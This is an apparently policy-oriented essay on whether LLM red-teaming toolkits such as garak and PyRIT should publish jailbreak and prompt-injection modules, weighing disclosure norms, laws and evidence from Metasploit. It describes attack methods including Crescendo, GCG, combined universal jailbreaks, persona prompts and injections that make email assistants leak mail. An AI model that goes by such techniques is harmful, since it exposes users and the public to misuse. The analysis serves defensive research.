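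A draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, published by Anthropic in 2026, helps separate the two kinds of harm. One of its four measures is discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. Another measure is ease of weaponization, the effort needed to turn a known technique into a running attack. Lantern's discoverability reached the maximum when the paper came out, so a module can't raise it further, but it can make the attack easier to run. If the maintainers waited, vendors would have time to prepare for less skilled attackers, but attackers who can work from the paper could still use the technique.

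Waiting hurts people who run their own applications. A bank with a customer-service chatbot can test Lantern, add a filter or limit what the chatbot can look up before the model's developer acts. Maintainers who insist on a fix first may also wait forever, because many vendors don't accept jailbreak reports or don't think jailbreaks can be fixed.

Disclosing techniques one at a time also doesn't cover the attacks users can create by combining them. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI assembled more than 60 common jailbreaks and wrote software to combine them automatically. It found numerous universal jailbreaks that worked on two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all those tested. Although the individual jailbreaks were public, FAR.AI treated the successful combinations as sensitive, giving developers a full report before publication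 and redacting the public version. PyRIT's users can similarly combine its attacks and converters, and a rule about when to merge each component into the toolkit would not prevent that.

On balance, maintainers have good reason to wait before merging an unpublished attack on a hosted model, as long as they set a deadline. For an attack already in a paper, only a short notice to the vendors seems justified, or a longer one if the module makes a difficult and dangerous attack easy.

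Few toolkits have a rule on whether a module must wait until the vendor has been told. garak's 2024 contribution file required responsible disclosure, but the current guide doesn't. PyRIT's developers only ask users to report flaws. garak's *Reporting hits*, a short page for people who have found something, mentions only AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database. AVID isn't among the eight systems that Longpre and colleagues credit with sharing or coordinating reports between organisations, and Cattell and colleagues say it lacks features for coordinated disclosure.

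### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

GitHub could remove a toolkit or one of its modules regardless of what the maintainers decide. Its policy dates from a dispute over an exploit for Exchange, Microsoft's email server.

In early March 2021 Microsoft, which owns GitHub, disclosed and patched a group of Exchange flaws known as ProxyLogon, which Chinese state-sponsored hackers were already exploiting. A week later a researcher worked out the flaws from the patches and uploaded a demonstration exploit to GitHub. Microsoft's security team removed it within six hours, according to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021). GitHub cited its acceptable use policies and the flaw's recent disclosure, according to The Hacker News (2021).

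Many security researchers objected. The security company Tenable argued in *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal stopped defenders from studying the exploit while attackers kept breaking into servers. Microsoft could reply that the patches were only a week old and many servers were still vulnerable, but it was hard for outsiders to trust its motives because it had removed an exploit for its own product from a site it owned.

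GitHub adopted a new policy in June 2021 after public comment. The policy, described in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), explicitly permits dual-use security code. GitHub assumes that people publish this code with good intentions, but it forbids using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause "technical harms", which include physical damage, downtime, denial of service, data loss and excessive use of resources.

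GitHub's current policy still allows it to remove code as it did with the ProxyLogon exploit. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict a particular copy of dual-use code to disrupt an attack that is using the site to deliver that code. It usually does this by requiring people to log in to see the code, and removes the code only as a last resort. The owner can appeal. GitHub also recommends, but doesn't require, that projects label potentially harmful content and give a contact address for abuse complaints.

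Toolkits like garak easily comply with these rules. The rules barely cover the most worrying jailbreaks, because obtaining weapons instructions from a model causes no downtime or data loss. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) proposes treating tools for making deepfakes similarly to malware, by banning actively harmful projects and allowing dual-use ones.

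GitHub's allowance for research may not extend to the npm registry, which it also runs and from which developers install JavaScript packages. GitHub regards npm as a place for running code rather than for research. Promptfoo's users commonly install it from npm. Microsoft would again have a conflict of interest if someone uploaded a damaging attack on one of its language models.

### Laws on making and supplying attack tools

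Most laws on hacking tools depend on the tool's purpose and its supplier's intent. Article 6 of the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, from 2001, requires countries to criminalise making or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access or interference with data, if the supplier intends someone to use it for such an offence. The article excludes tools for "the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". Publishing garak to help companies test their own chatbots should fall well outside the article's scope.

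Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader. Anyone who makes or supplies a program intending it to be used for a computer misuse offence can be imprisoned for up to two years. It is also an offence to supply a program "believing that it is likely to be used" for one, even if the supplier does not want that to happen. This is a problem for a project with thousands of anonymous users, because its maintainers can be fairly sure that a few are criminals. However, garak's developers have conceded only that their tool "may" help such users, and the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors in its guidance to consider whether a tool is widely used for legitimate purposes.

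Section 202c of Germany's criminal code punishes people who prepare certain computer crimes by making or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit them. Security companies feared that the law would make their ordinary tools illegal. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints about it as inadmissible. The court reasoned that the law covers a program only if its developer made it for an illegal purpose, not merely because criminals could use it, and that this purpose must show outwardly, for example in the program's design or marketing.

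The United States has no general federal offence matching Article 6. When it ratified the convention in 2006, it reserved the right not to apply the article to tools for interfering with data or systems. Prosecutors can charge a toolmaker with conspiracy or with aiding another person's break-in, but they must show that the toolmaker knowingly joined the crime or meant to assist it. Publishing code for everyone, with a warning to use it only with permission, is poor evidence of either.

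American law gives less certain protection to the people who run the tools. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The policy is about security flaws, so it may not cover someone who tests a model for harmful or biased answers. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt that kind of testing from the ban on circumventing copyright protections, after the Copyright Office found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the platforms' control over access.

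Developers' promises not to sue, known as safe harbours, fill part of the gap. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others. But testing for harmful answers often breaks a developer's terms of use, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a safe harbour may not cover jailbreaks if its policy excludes them.

Computer crime laws also apply more clearly to some modules than to others. A prompt injection that makes an email assistant forward its owner's messages looks a lot like illegal access. But a person who jailbreaks a chatbot from their own account has permission to use it, though not in that way, and the danger comes from what they learn. The laws are therefore least clear about the modules that could do the most harm outside the computer.

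Good intentions are not always a legal defence. Longpre and colleagues note that possessing sexual images of children, or submitting them as evidence, may be illegal even if the images are synthetic. Anyone whose toolkit automatically saves an image model's output runs this risk.

Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, researchers may not publish details of a vulnerability in a network product before a fix is available, or share them with any overseas organisation except the vendor (*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, 2026). If the rules cover language models, a contributor in China who submitted an unfixed jailbreak to garak's public GitHub page could break both restrictions.

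No maintainer of garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo or Metasploit is known to have been prosecuted for publishing the tool. Prosecutors have pursued people who sold tools to criminals. Taylor Huddleston, an American programmer, wrote a remote-access program called NanoCore and offered it on a hacking forum. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, admitting he knew some buyers intended to use the program illegally. He was sentenced to 33 months in prison.

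## Does the case for Metasploit carry over to language models?

Derczynski and colleagues defend the release of garak partly on the grounds that published exploits in conventional security motivated research into mitigations. This argument works only if published attacks on language models help defenders in the same way. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a method for checking such arguments.

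Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute over GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of the model, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake text, and called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Critics of the decision also drew on computer security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, wrote that researchers needed access to such models to guard against malicious use. One of two students who had replicated GPT-2 objected that people who find software flaws often delay publication by only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers were borrowing ideas from computer security without checking whether those ideas applied to AI.

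### Who gains from a publication

The framework compares how much a publication helps attackers cause harm with how much it helps defenders prevent it. It leaves out other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, so it isn't enough on its own to decide whether to publish.

How much attackers gain from a publication depends on two factors. The first is counterfactual possession, meaning whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from other attackers. The second is their capacity to absorb and apply the knowledge, which depends on whether they would read and understand the publication, what else they would need to cause harm, and whether they could exploit defensive knowledge, such as the design of a detector.

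The attackers who gain most are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A finding that only a handful of scientists could have made extends this zone to stronger attackers, because even they would have missed it. Ready-made exploit code extends it to less capable attackers, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "script kiddie" case. They expect code to matter most to this group, since capable attackers can rebuild it from the paper.

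Defenders' gain depends on the same two factors and on three more:

- **Resources for finding a solution.** Publication may lead more people and organisations to work on the problem.
- **Whether an effective solution exists.** A weakness may be superficial or built into the system, and defenders may or may not be able to detect attacks on it.
- **The cost of spreading the solution.** Sometimes one organisation can change a system for everybody, and sometimes many people must each act.

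Whether publishing a kind of flaw helps defenders more or attackers more, the net benefit or harm is greater when the flaw is more serious.

### Why software flaws often favour disclosure

By this method, disclosing a software flaw often improves security. Attackers are fairly likely to find the flaw anyway, since new flaws appear constantly and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, automatic updates deliver it, and it removes the flaw completely.

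Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in locks. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was for owners to replace the master-key system in each building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible for publishing the method, though such a disclosure would have been fairly normal in computer security.

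*PoCEvolve* (2026) gives some support to the claim about patches. It examined 26,803 publicly catalogued software flaws with patches on GitHub. For 97.1% of them, the developers had written the fix before the flaw entered the catalogue, by a median of 18 days. This percentage overstates how often a patch comes first, because the sample leaves out flaws that nobody had fixed.

The argument also only partly supports Metasploit. It favours disclosing a flaw after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch, but a working exploit gives extra help to people who couldn't have written one, and Metasploit also accepts exploits for unpatched flaws. Even specialists such as Marcus Ranum couldn't tell whether its benefits outweighed its risks, so the case for the AI toolkits relies on one that was never fully settled in computer security.

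### Why Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be different

In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly worried about people using AI against other people. In one of their examples, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which is useful and very hard to change.

Detecting the fake speech might not help much either. A company would have to monitor its calls, and the detector would sometimes flag genuine callers. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. Grover is a model that writes fake news, and when its developers discarded the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

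Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would be bad for security "in a significant fraction of cases", and that this would happen more often than in computer security. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applied their framework to releasing models and also tentatively found that openness would favour attackers more than it does in software.

Neither conclusion automatically applies to attack modules, so each factor needs to be checked separately for them. A module attacks an AI system, which has an operator who can usually change it, but no operator is in charge of the public's habit of trusting voices.

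### What attackers and defenders already have

Many attackers can get jailbreaks without a toolkit. *Blind Compliance* (2026), which analyses a jailbreak by a named creator, defends its publication on the grounds that jailbreaks circulate freely in jailbreaking communities but get little study elsewhere. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework allows this argument because the argument concerns what attackers already share with each other.

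*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) uses a similar defence, saying that its jailbreaks are no more powerful than existing ones or than uncensored models. This is reasonable if attackers do have equally good alternatives. But Shevlane and Dafoe reject the related excuse that a publication adds only a little to the existing literature, as well as the excuse that another group will soon publish the same work. If every group reasoned this way, all would publish and none would accept responsibility. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

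They also advise researchers to judge the whole line of work a paper belongs to, because later work may remove a weakness that makes the first version seem harmless. Some people dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because its output was hard to steer, but newer models were soon easier to steer.

By this standard, garak's maintainers can't justify including a dangerous attack by saying that PyRIT will include it anyway. Lantern, the hypothetical long-conversation jailbreak, is a harder case because its paper is already public. Maintainers are responsible only for the extra help a module gives to people who couldn't have carried out the attack using the paper alone. The question for them is whether every toolkit should package attacks of this kind.

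A module also takes an attacker closer to some harms than to others. A fraudster who uses one to get a customer's details from a bank's chatbot already has what he wanted, but someone who extracts instructions for a weapon still needs materials, skill and time.

The largest AI developers are probably the defenders who need public modules least. Shevlane and Dafoe observed that a company like Facebook, with many AI researchers, was more likely than most to discover a relevant attack independently. OpenAI has a similar advantage in GPT-Red. But a bank that has built a chatbot on another company's model could use a Lantern module to learn something it would not otherwise have known.

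### Whether a fix works

A good software patch closes a flaw however the attacker words the input. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) explains why developers can't reliably do this for a language model. Developers can train the model further or try to make it unlearn something, but the weakness may survive in a less visible form. Retraining from scratch is more reliable but too expensive to repeat for every discovery. Even a model trained only on safe data can produce unsafe text, because it is designed to generate new text.

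Flaws in other kinds of AI are also hard to fix. Researchers have known for over a decade that small changes to an image can fool an image classifier, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) reports little progress in preventing this. It concludes that AI flaws need more careful disclosure than flaws in conventional software, though it acknowledges that some of those can't be patched either.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the two attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into something like a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this completely by using queries that keep the user's text separate from the commands. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it.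 David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, and warns against blocking known phrases because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

Filters that learn from examples do better than lists of phrases. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well developers could block a type of jailbreak after seeing one example of it. They used six methods, including Crescendo and Skeleton Key, both in PyRIT. For each method, a language model wrote up to a thousand imitations of one successful example, and the researchers trained a filter on the imitations. The best filter reduced the success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same types and by 93.6% for altered versions, such as Crescendo with encoded messages.

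These results make jailbreaks look easier to fix than Zingg and colleagues' account suggests, but they come from a favourable test. The researchers chose the alterations themselves, while real attackers can keep changing a prompt until it gets through. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who learn how the filter works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

FAR.AI adapted old attacks for its tests in July 2026. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, the testers expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly, because developers block prompts that circulate widely. So they rebuilt most of the attacks, treating public sources as "a supply of mechanisms, not of ready-made attacks". Combinations of the rebuilt attacks still worked against some leading models.

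How well the comparison with Metasploit holds depends partly on a module's form. A set of fixed prompts loses its value much as an exploit does once people install the patch, but a general method for generating new conversations may keep working through several rounds of fixes.

### How quickly a fix reaches users

The developer of a hosted model can deliver a fix faster than most software vendors. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company believed the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5.

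Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable 5 returned with a classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". The model returned less than three weeks after the order, and customers didn't have to install anything. The jailbreak was apparently minor. Anthropic said that the demonstration had found a few simple, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

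Software patches can take months to arrive. *Aftershock* (2026) measured how long fixes for flaws in Linux, on which Android is based, took to reach Google's Pixel phones. The median was 181 days, and none arrived within 60 days. The sample was small, with eight combinations of flaw and phone, but the result weakens the assumption that patches spread easily.

Open-weight models are much harder to fix than either. Zingg and colleagues point out that developers have no established way to send updates to people running their own copies. Some people run the model offline, and others have modified it in ways that an update might break. Anyone planning to misuse the model can keep the old version. The developer also can't make people use a filter on their own computers.

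But a jailbreak module gives attackers little extra help against an open-weight model. Zingg and colleagues note that people can cheaply remove such a model's safety training by training it further. A low-skilled attacker can skip that step by downloading a model somebody else has already modified.

The greater danger is that attackers will use an open-weight model to develop attacks on hosted ones. They can do this with GCG, which Derczynski and colleagues recommend to garak's users partly because its attacks transfer well to other models.

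### Who is harmed

Moore could tell administrators to patch their systems because the administrators were the ones at risk. Zingg and colleagues explain that a software flaw usually harms the organisation running the software or its customers. The organisation therefore has a reason to install the patch, and each time one does, attackers have one fewer target.

A jailbreak that reveals weapons instructions, by contrast, can harm people who have never used the model. A bank can't protect them by strengthening its own chatbot, because the attacker will choose a weaker model. Shevlane and Dafoe's concern about harms outside the computer applies here, since a software update can't protect the public from a weapon.

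Moore's claim that public exploits push users to patch doesn't apply to these jailbreaks. Publicity can still pressure a model's developer, as the Fable 5 case suggests, but the public bears the risk while the developer works on a fix.

Prompt injection is closer to conventional hacking. The victims are usually the application's own users, and the company that built it has good reason to protect them. Publishing the attack may push that company to act.

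### One deployment or many

If Lantern worked against only one hosted model, Metasploit's rule against attacks on a service with only one deployed copy would seem to exclude it.

But many companies build applications on the same hosted model, and each can protect its own application or switch to another model. The rule therefore clearly excludes an attack that works only on the developer's own chat service, such as one that exposes other customers' saved conversations. It is less clear whether the rule excludes an attack that also works through other companies' applications.

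Lantern works on three commercial models and one open-weight model, which makes it more like an exploit for a popular content management system. Owners of other models can't know whether their models are vulnerable without testing them. Attacks often transfer between very different models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example of a prompt written for a large Llama 3 model that also worked on a tiny older one. It also investigates whether defenders can use this transfer to catch attacks before they reach the main model. But in FAR.AI's tests, some techniques helped across models and subjects, while others helped only in some cases.

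An attack that works on many models also gives attackers more targets. Metasploit's maintainers treat wide deployment as a reason to include an exploit, which makes sense if every owner can install a patch. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, a larger potential harm magnifies the effect of disclosure, whether good or bad, so wide deployment can't justify publication by itself.

An attack can also put many more systems at risk than there are organisations able to fix the underlying model. Thousands of applications may use the three commercial models that Lantern works on, but only three developers can retrain those models. If the main danger is that Lantern gets the models to reveal weapons instructions, its discoverers can warn all three developers privately. A public module is more useful if the main danger is to the applications, since nobody could contact everyone who built one.

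### What providers and builders can do

Supporters of public modules have a good reply to many of these concerns. An attack on a hosted model has to pass through the provider's servers, whereas a software vendor may never hear about a break-in to a company's copy of its program. If a fraudster runs Lantern against a hosted model, the provider can log the conversations, recognise the pattern, ban the account and train a filter on the attempts. A public module makes this easier, because the provider can run it and learn what the attack looks like.

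The provider can also combine several defences, so an attack that beats one may still fail against another. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the most robust safeguards it tested appeared to result from more than a year of work on such combinations. A developer may therefore make attacks much harder even if it can't remove the weakness from the model. Piao and colleagues suggest that companies using AI may have to buy filters as separate products, in which case a toolkit could help them check whether the filters work.

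David C recommends that application builders limit what a model may do while it reads text from an outsider, which is often more reliable than filtering. If an email assistant loses the ability to forward messages whenever it reads a stranger's email, an attacker can't use it to leak mail that way, however the hidden instruction is worded. This works even though the model is as easy to confuse as before. David C also suggests logging failed attempts to use the application's tools, because an attacker will probably need several tries.

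The builder can use a prompt injection module to test whether the new limits work, just as administrators used Metasploit to check their patches.

This reply is less convincing for jailbreaks that reveal dangerous knowledge. A provider that bans an account can't take back the instructions it has already given. Peng and colleagues warn that a quick response may not be enough when a single answer can cause serious harm. They expect a quick response to work better if attackers need many exchanges or try a jailbreak on mild requests before dangerous ones. *AI Security Leaderboard* warns that attackers can "shop around", so a fix by one provider may only send them to another. And if an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, no provider can log the attempts.

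### Where the comparison fits

The comparison with Metasploit works best when many organisations are at risk and each can act on a test result, and worst when only a few developers can provide a fix and the likely victims are members of the public.

| Kind of module | Who can act on the result | How well the comparison fits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection against applications that use private data or tools | Each application's builder, by limiting permissions | Well, although the model remains vulnerable |
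| Jailbreak that produces insults or other minor harms | Builders and model developers | Fairly well, because they can learn from early failures |
| Attack that works only on one developer's own service | That developer | Badly; a private report is enough |
| Jailbreak that reveals dangerous knowledge on several hosted models | A few developers | Badly; one success may be enough to cause harm |
| Jailbreak of an open-weight model | Companies running the model, but only for their own copies | Partly; fixes don't reach attackers, but the module adds little to what they can do |
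| Search for new attacks, such as GCG | Model developers, by training better filters | Uncertain; depends on how well the attacks transfer to hosted models |

Lantern could belong in several rows, because the same method might produce an insult or instructions for a weapon. Leaving out its fifty harmful requests doesn't solve this, since an attacker can easily write another. Its maintainers would need to know the most dangerous requests the method gets current models to answer, and how reliably.

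## How much does a ready-made module help a low-skilled attacker?

A module's uplift is how much more people can do with it than without it. Suppose a fraudster uses Lantern, the hypothetical long-conversation jailbreak, to get a customer's details out of a bank's chatbot. The module provided uplift if he would otherwise have given up, but not if he would have copied a prompt from Reddit that worked as well. Counting every crime in which somebody used a module therefore overstates the harm it does.

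A module can also provide uplift by saving time. If it saves an expert a week of programming, the expert can use that week to attack someone else, even if the first attack would have succeeded without the module.

A module gives the most help to people who can use an attack but couldn't have invented it, the group in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". Experts can usually build the attack from the paper. Many beginners will fail even with the module, because they can't configure it or don't know what to do when the first attempt doesn't work.

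### A worked example

Suppose a jailbreak is described only in a difficult research paper, and 1,220 people (an invented number) would like to misuse it. A toolkit's maintainers then turn it into a module.

| Attackers | Number | Succeed without the module | Succeed with it | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 1,000 | 2% (20 people) | 10% (100) | 80 |
| Middling | 200 | 30% (60) | 60% (120) | 60 |
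| Expert | 20 | 95% (19) | 96% (about 19) | Almost none |
| Total | 1,220 | 99 | About 239 | About 140 |

The module raises the success rate of moderately skilled attackers by 30 percentage points, compared with 8 for unskilled attackers and 1 for experts. But unskilled attackers account for more than half of the extra successes, because there are five times as many of them as moderately skilled attackers.

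The module may also prompt developers to fix the weakness, and a fix stops some of the people who would have succeeded without the module. To bring the total back down to 99, fixes must stop 140 of the 239 successful attacks, or about 59%. Only fixes that the module prompted count, which excludes any that a developer was already working on after reading the paper.

A fix must also arrive in time. If the attacks are spread evenly over a year, a perfect fix has to reach everyone within about five months to stop 59% of them. If most of the attacks come in the first week, it has to arrive within days to stop the same share.

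A module helps much less if the attack is already easy to copy. Suppose the attack is a handwritten prompt posted on a popular forum, and 9% of unskilled attackers, 55% of moderately skilled attackers and 96% of experts succeed without a module. That makes 219 successes. The module adds only 20 more, and fixes need to stop only 8% of attacks to offset that increase.

| Assumption | Successes without the module | Successes with it | Share that fixes must stop |
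|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult paper | 99 | 239 | 59% |
| Prompt already on a forum | 219 | 239 | 8% |
| Difficult paper, and the module attracts 500 more unskilled attackers | 99 | 289 | 66% |

In these figures, every success counts as equally harmful. If an expert's success did ten times as much harm as anyone else's, the 59% in the first row would fall to about 34%, because the module hardly helps experts.

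### Which open-source tools criminals adopt

People in conventional security have argued for years about offensive security tools, which include Metasploit and many smaller projects. Litvak (2020) summarised the two sides in *Advanced Pasta Threat*. Critics say that free tools arm attackers and save them from having to develop their own. Supporters say that the tools educate defenders, keep penetration testers up to date and bring new people into an understaffed profession. Litvak found very little evidence for either view.

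Litvak, who worked at the security company Intezer, tried to supply some. *The OST map* describes how he compiled leading open-source tools with many different settings to produce all the patterns their code could leave in a finished program, then searched for those patterns in a database of millions of malware samples. The Daily Swig (2020) reports that he compared 80 projects with samples that security companies had attributed to known groups, and added 29 script-based tools from the companies' published reports. That makes 109, but Information Security Buzz's *Expert On Malware Gangs Love Open Source Offensive Hacking Tools* (2020) gives the total as 129, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

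Attackers most often adopted memory injection libraries, which run malicious code inside another program's memory, and remote access trojans, which let an attacker control somebody else's computer. Litvak told The Daily Swig that he had doubts about how beneficial remote access trojans are, because they "pack all the features you need for your next intrusion".

He sorted the attackers into three levels. The least skilled pasted in code they barely understood and often forgot to remove text that gave them away. The middle level, mostly ordinary cybercriminals, understood the tools and customised them. The most skilled, often working for governments, combined public tools with their own. One such group, Turla, had used Metasploit for two years to break in. If an attempt failed, the defenders found only traces of a tool that anyone could have used.

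Turla could have written its own software, so its use of Metasploit shows that adoption is a poor measure of uplift. Litvak's map shows which groups used which tools, but not what they would have done without them. His method also misses attackers who leave no malware behind, and it probably detects careless copying more easily than skilful reuse. He said that hard data on the benefits of the tools was still missing.

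The security company Recorded Future found Metasploit on 1,122 of the servers that attackers used to control hijacked computers in 2020, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. It found Cobalt Strike, a commercial testing tool, on another 1,441, and the two together made up a quarter of the total. The researchers thought that good documentation and graphical interfaces made such tools easier for inexperienced attackers to use, but several of the groups using them worked for governments, so the count doesn't show how much the tools helped low-skilled attackers.

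If criminals treat AI toolkits the same way, they will value the general-purpose code more than any single attack. In PyRIT, this would be the converters and the code that runs long conversations, which save work on every target. A rule that excludes a few dangerous jailbreaks would not remove this code.

Some defenders want the tools to stay public. In the conference talk *Offensive Security Tooling is Great, Here is a Defender Telling You Why* (Hartong, 2020), Olaf Hartong argued that experienced detection teams benefit from the research behind the tools. Litvak's work gives his argument some support, because Intezer used the code patterns to find malware that other products had almost entirely missed.

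### Whether published exploits lead to more attacks

Researchers have studied the publication of exploits more closely than the adoption of tools. They agree fairly well that publication makes attacks start sooner.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare flaws that researchers announced to everyone at once with flaws they first reported privately. Attacks on the publicly announced flaws began sooner, reached more firms and ended sooner, but the total number of attacks was about the same. In a post for the LSE Business Review, they inferred that public announcement also sped up defences, so attackers moved on earlier. They didn't conclude that private reporting was better.

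Their study covers information about flaws rather than working code, which is what a module provides. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (Cyentia Institute, 2021), by the research firm Cyentia Institute and the security company Kenna, examined exploit code directly. It combined Kenna's data from nearly 500 organisations with records of attacks on flaws published between 2017 and 2020. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks started an average of 98 days earlier. Among exploited flaws, those with public exploit code saw nearly 15 times as much activity, across six times as many organisations.

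The study also reports that 6.5% of flaws had public exploit code, 3.7% were exploited and 1.3% were in both groups. Attackers therefore exploited a fifth of the flaws with public code but fewer than 3% of the rest.

The published code may not have caused the difference, because researchers like to write exploits for serious flaws in popular programs, which attackers would choose anyway. Published code might also make attacks easier to notice, because security companies can use it to write detection signatures. When the preceding volume came out, Cyentia co-founder Baker accepted that the link needed more research, and TMCnet (2020) reported the caveat about detection. The later volume weakens the detection explanation, because signatures arrived later for flaws whose exploits preceded the patch, though researchers and attackers may still be choosing the same flaws. According to Help Net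 Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*, Kenna's chief technology officer said the research "should remove any doubt" that early publication is harmful, but a correlation can't remove that doubt.

Other work finds a weaker link between public exploit code and real attacks. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) cites Allodi and Massacci's conclusion that code in the public Exploit Database is a poor indicator of real attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* followed more than 100,000 flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, and describes public code and real attacks as "only loosely linked". In its largest group of vendors, 4.75% of flaws had public exploit code by October 2026 and 1.49% had been attacked.

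The same data gives some support to HD Moore's claim that criminals are usually ahead. Depending on the vendor group, attackers were already using 25% to 57% of the exploited flaws when the flaws became public. A module could not have started those attacks, though it could have helped more people join in.

Defenders can take weeks to catch up with published exploits. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) examined 33 flaws that had both a published exploit and a published rule for detecting attacks in a computer's logs. The exploit came out a median of 22 days before the rule.

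### Who uses a new exploit first

If publishing an exploit mainly helped low-skilled attackers, one would expect its use to spread gradually as they heard about it. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007), in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, looked for this pattern in four years of data from honeypots (decoy computers that record attacks on themselves) at about 50 sites in 30 countries.

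The researchers first ran the exploits from Metasploit 2.7 against one of their own decoys to learn what traces each one left. About 19,000 of the 150,000 groups of attacks in their records had left similar traces. Many of these were unrelated to Metasploit, so the researchers kept only the 700 or so whose activity peaked within five days of the matching module's release.

Use of the new modules peaked one day after release and died away within another day or two. A few attackers had used the exploits before Metasploit published them. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier concluded that organised people, not script kiddies, were behind the attacks, and that they followed the releases closely and probably had networks of hijacked computers ready. They warned that publishing new modules helped such groups.

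This result comes partly from their method. They kept only attacks that peaked near the release date, which excluded any exploit that unskilled people took up slowly over several weeks. They found a sharp burst with two looser filters as well, but both still required activity close to a release. The decoys also recorded mainly attacks that swept large parts of the internet, so they would usually have missed a teenager attacking one particular website.

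The study is still good evidence that some capable attackers use new modules as soon as they are released. Experts gained almost nothing in the worked example because it counted only whether they succeeded, but a group that can attack thousands of machines on the day of release may gain a lot from not having to write the exploit that week.

Older data suggests that unskilled attackers need code that works easily. In 2000, an article in the computing magazine ;login: compared the release dates of several exploits with the number of websites that vandals defaced each day. After an exploit for a file-transfer program came out in November 1999, defacements jumped only after a delay. The article attributes the delay to problems with the first versions of the code, because better versions appeared over the following weeks. When an exploit becomes easy to use may therefore matter more than when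 it becomes public.

Exploit code posted online is still unreliable. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck accepted only about 45% of the new GitHub exploits it reviewed in the first seven and a half months of 2026, down from about 51% in the previous couple of years. Most of the rejected projects contained no exploit. Others were AI-written fakes, and some installed malware on the computer that ran them. Experts can tell a real exploit from these by reading the code, but beginners often can't. They don't need to when they use a module that maintainers have reviewed and tested.

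People who write exploits know that others may misuse them. Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues (2026), in *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, interviewed 16 of these writers and found moral reasoning that places responsibility for misuse on somebody else. They also found that the writers vary how much they publish, from code that only causes a harmless crash to a complete attack, and that a vendor's response strongly influences this choice. The crash code helps a low-skilled attacker much less than a complete attack does, because the difficult part is turning the crash into a break-in.

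### Where people get jailbreaks

Jailbreaking a chatbot without a toolkit is easier than breaking into a server without one. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites a study that identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. Their methods include telling a model to adopt an unrestricted persona and setting a request inside a story. The paper also cites research in which ordinary persuasion, such as appeals to emotion or authority, made jailbreaks considerably more successful. Anyone who can write a message can try these methods without installing a toolkit such as garak.

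*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) measured the complexity of people's jailbreaks in more than 2 million real conversations with language models and found that it was limited. This would fit with most people rewording prompts by hand, although a toolkit can also produce simple-looking prompts.

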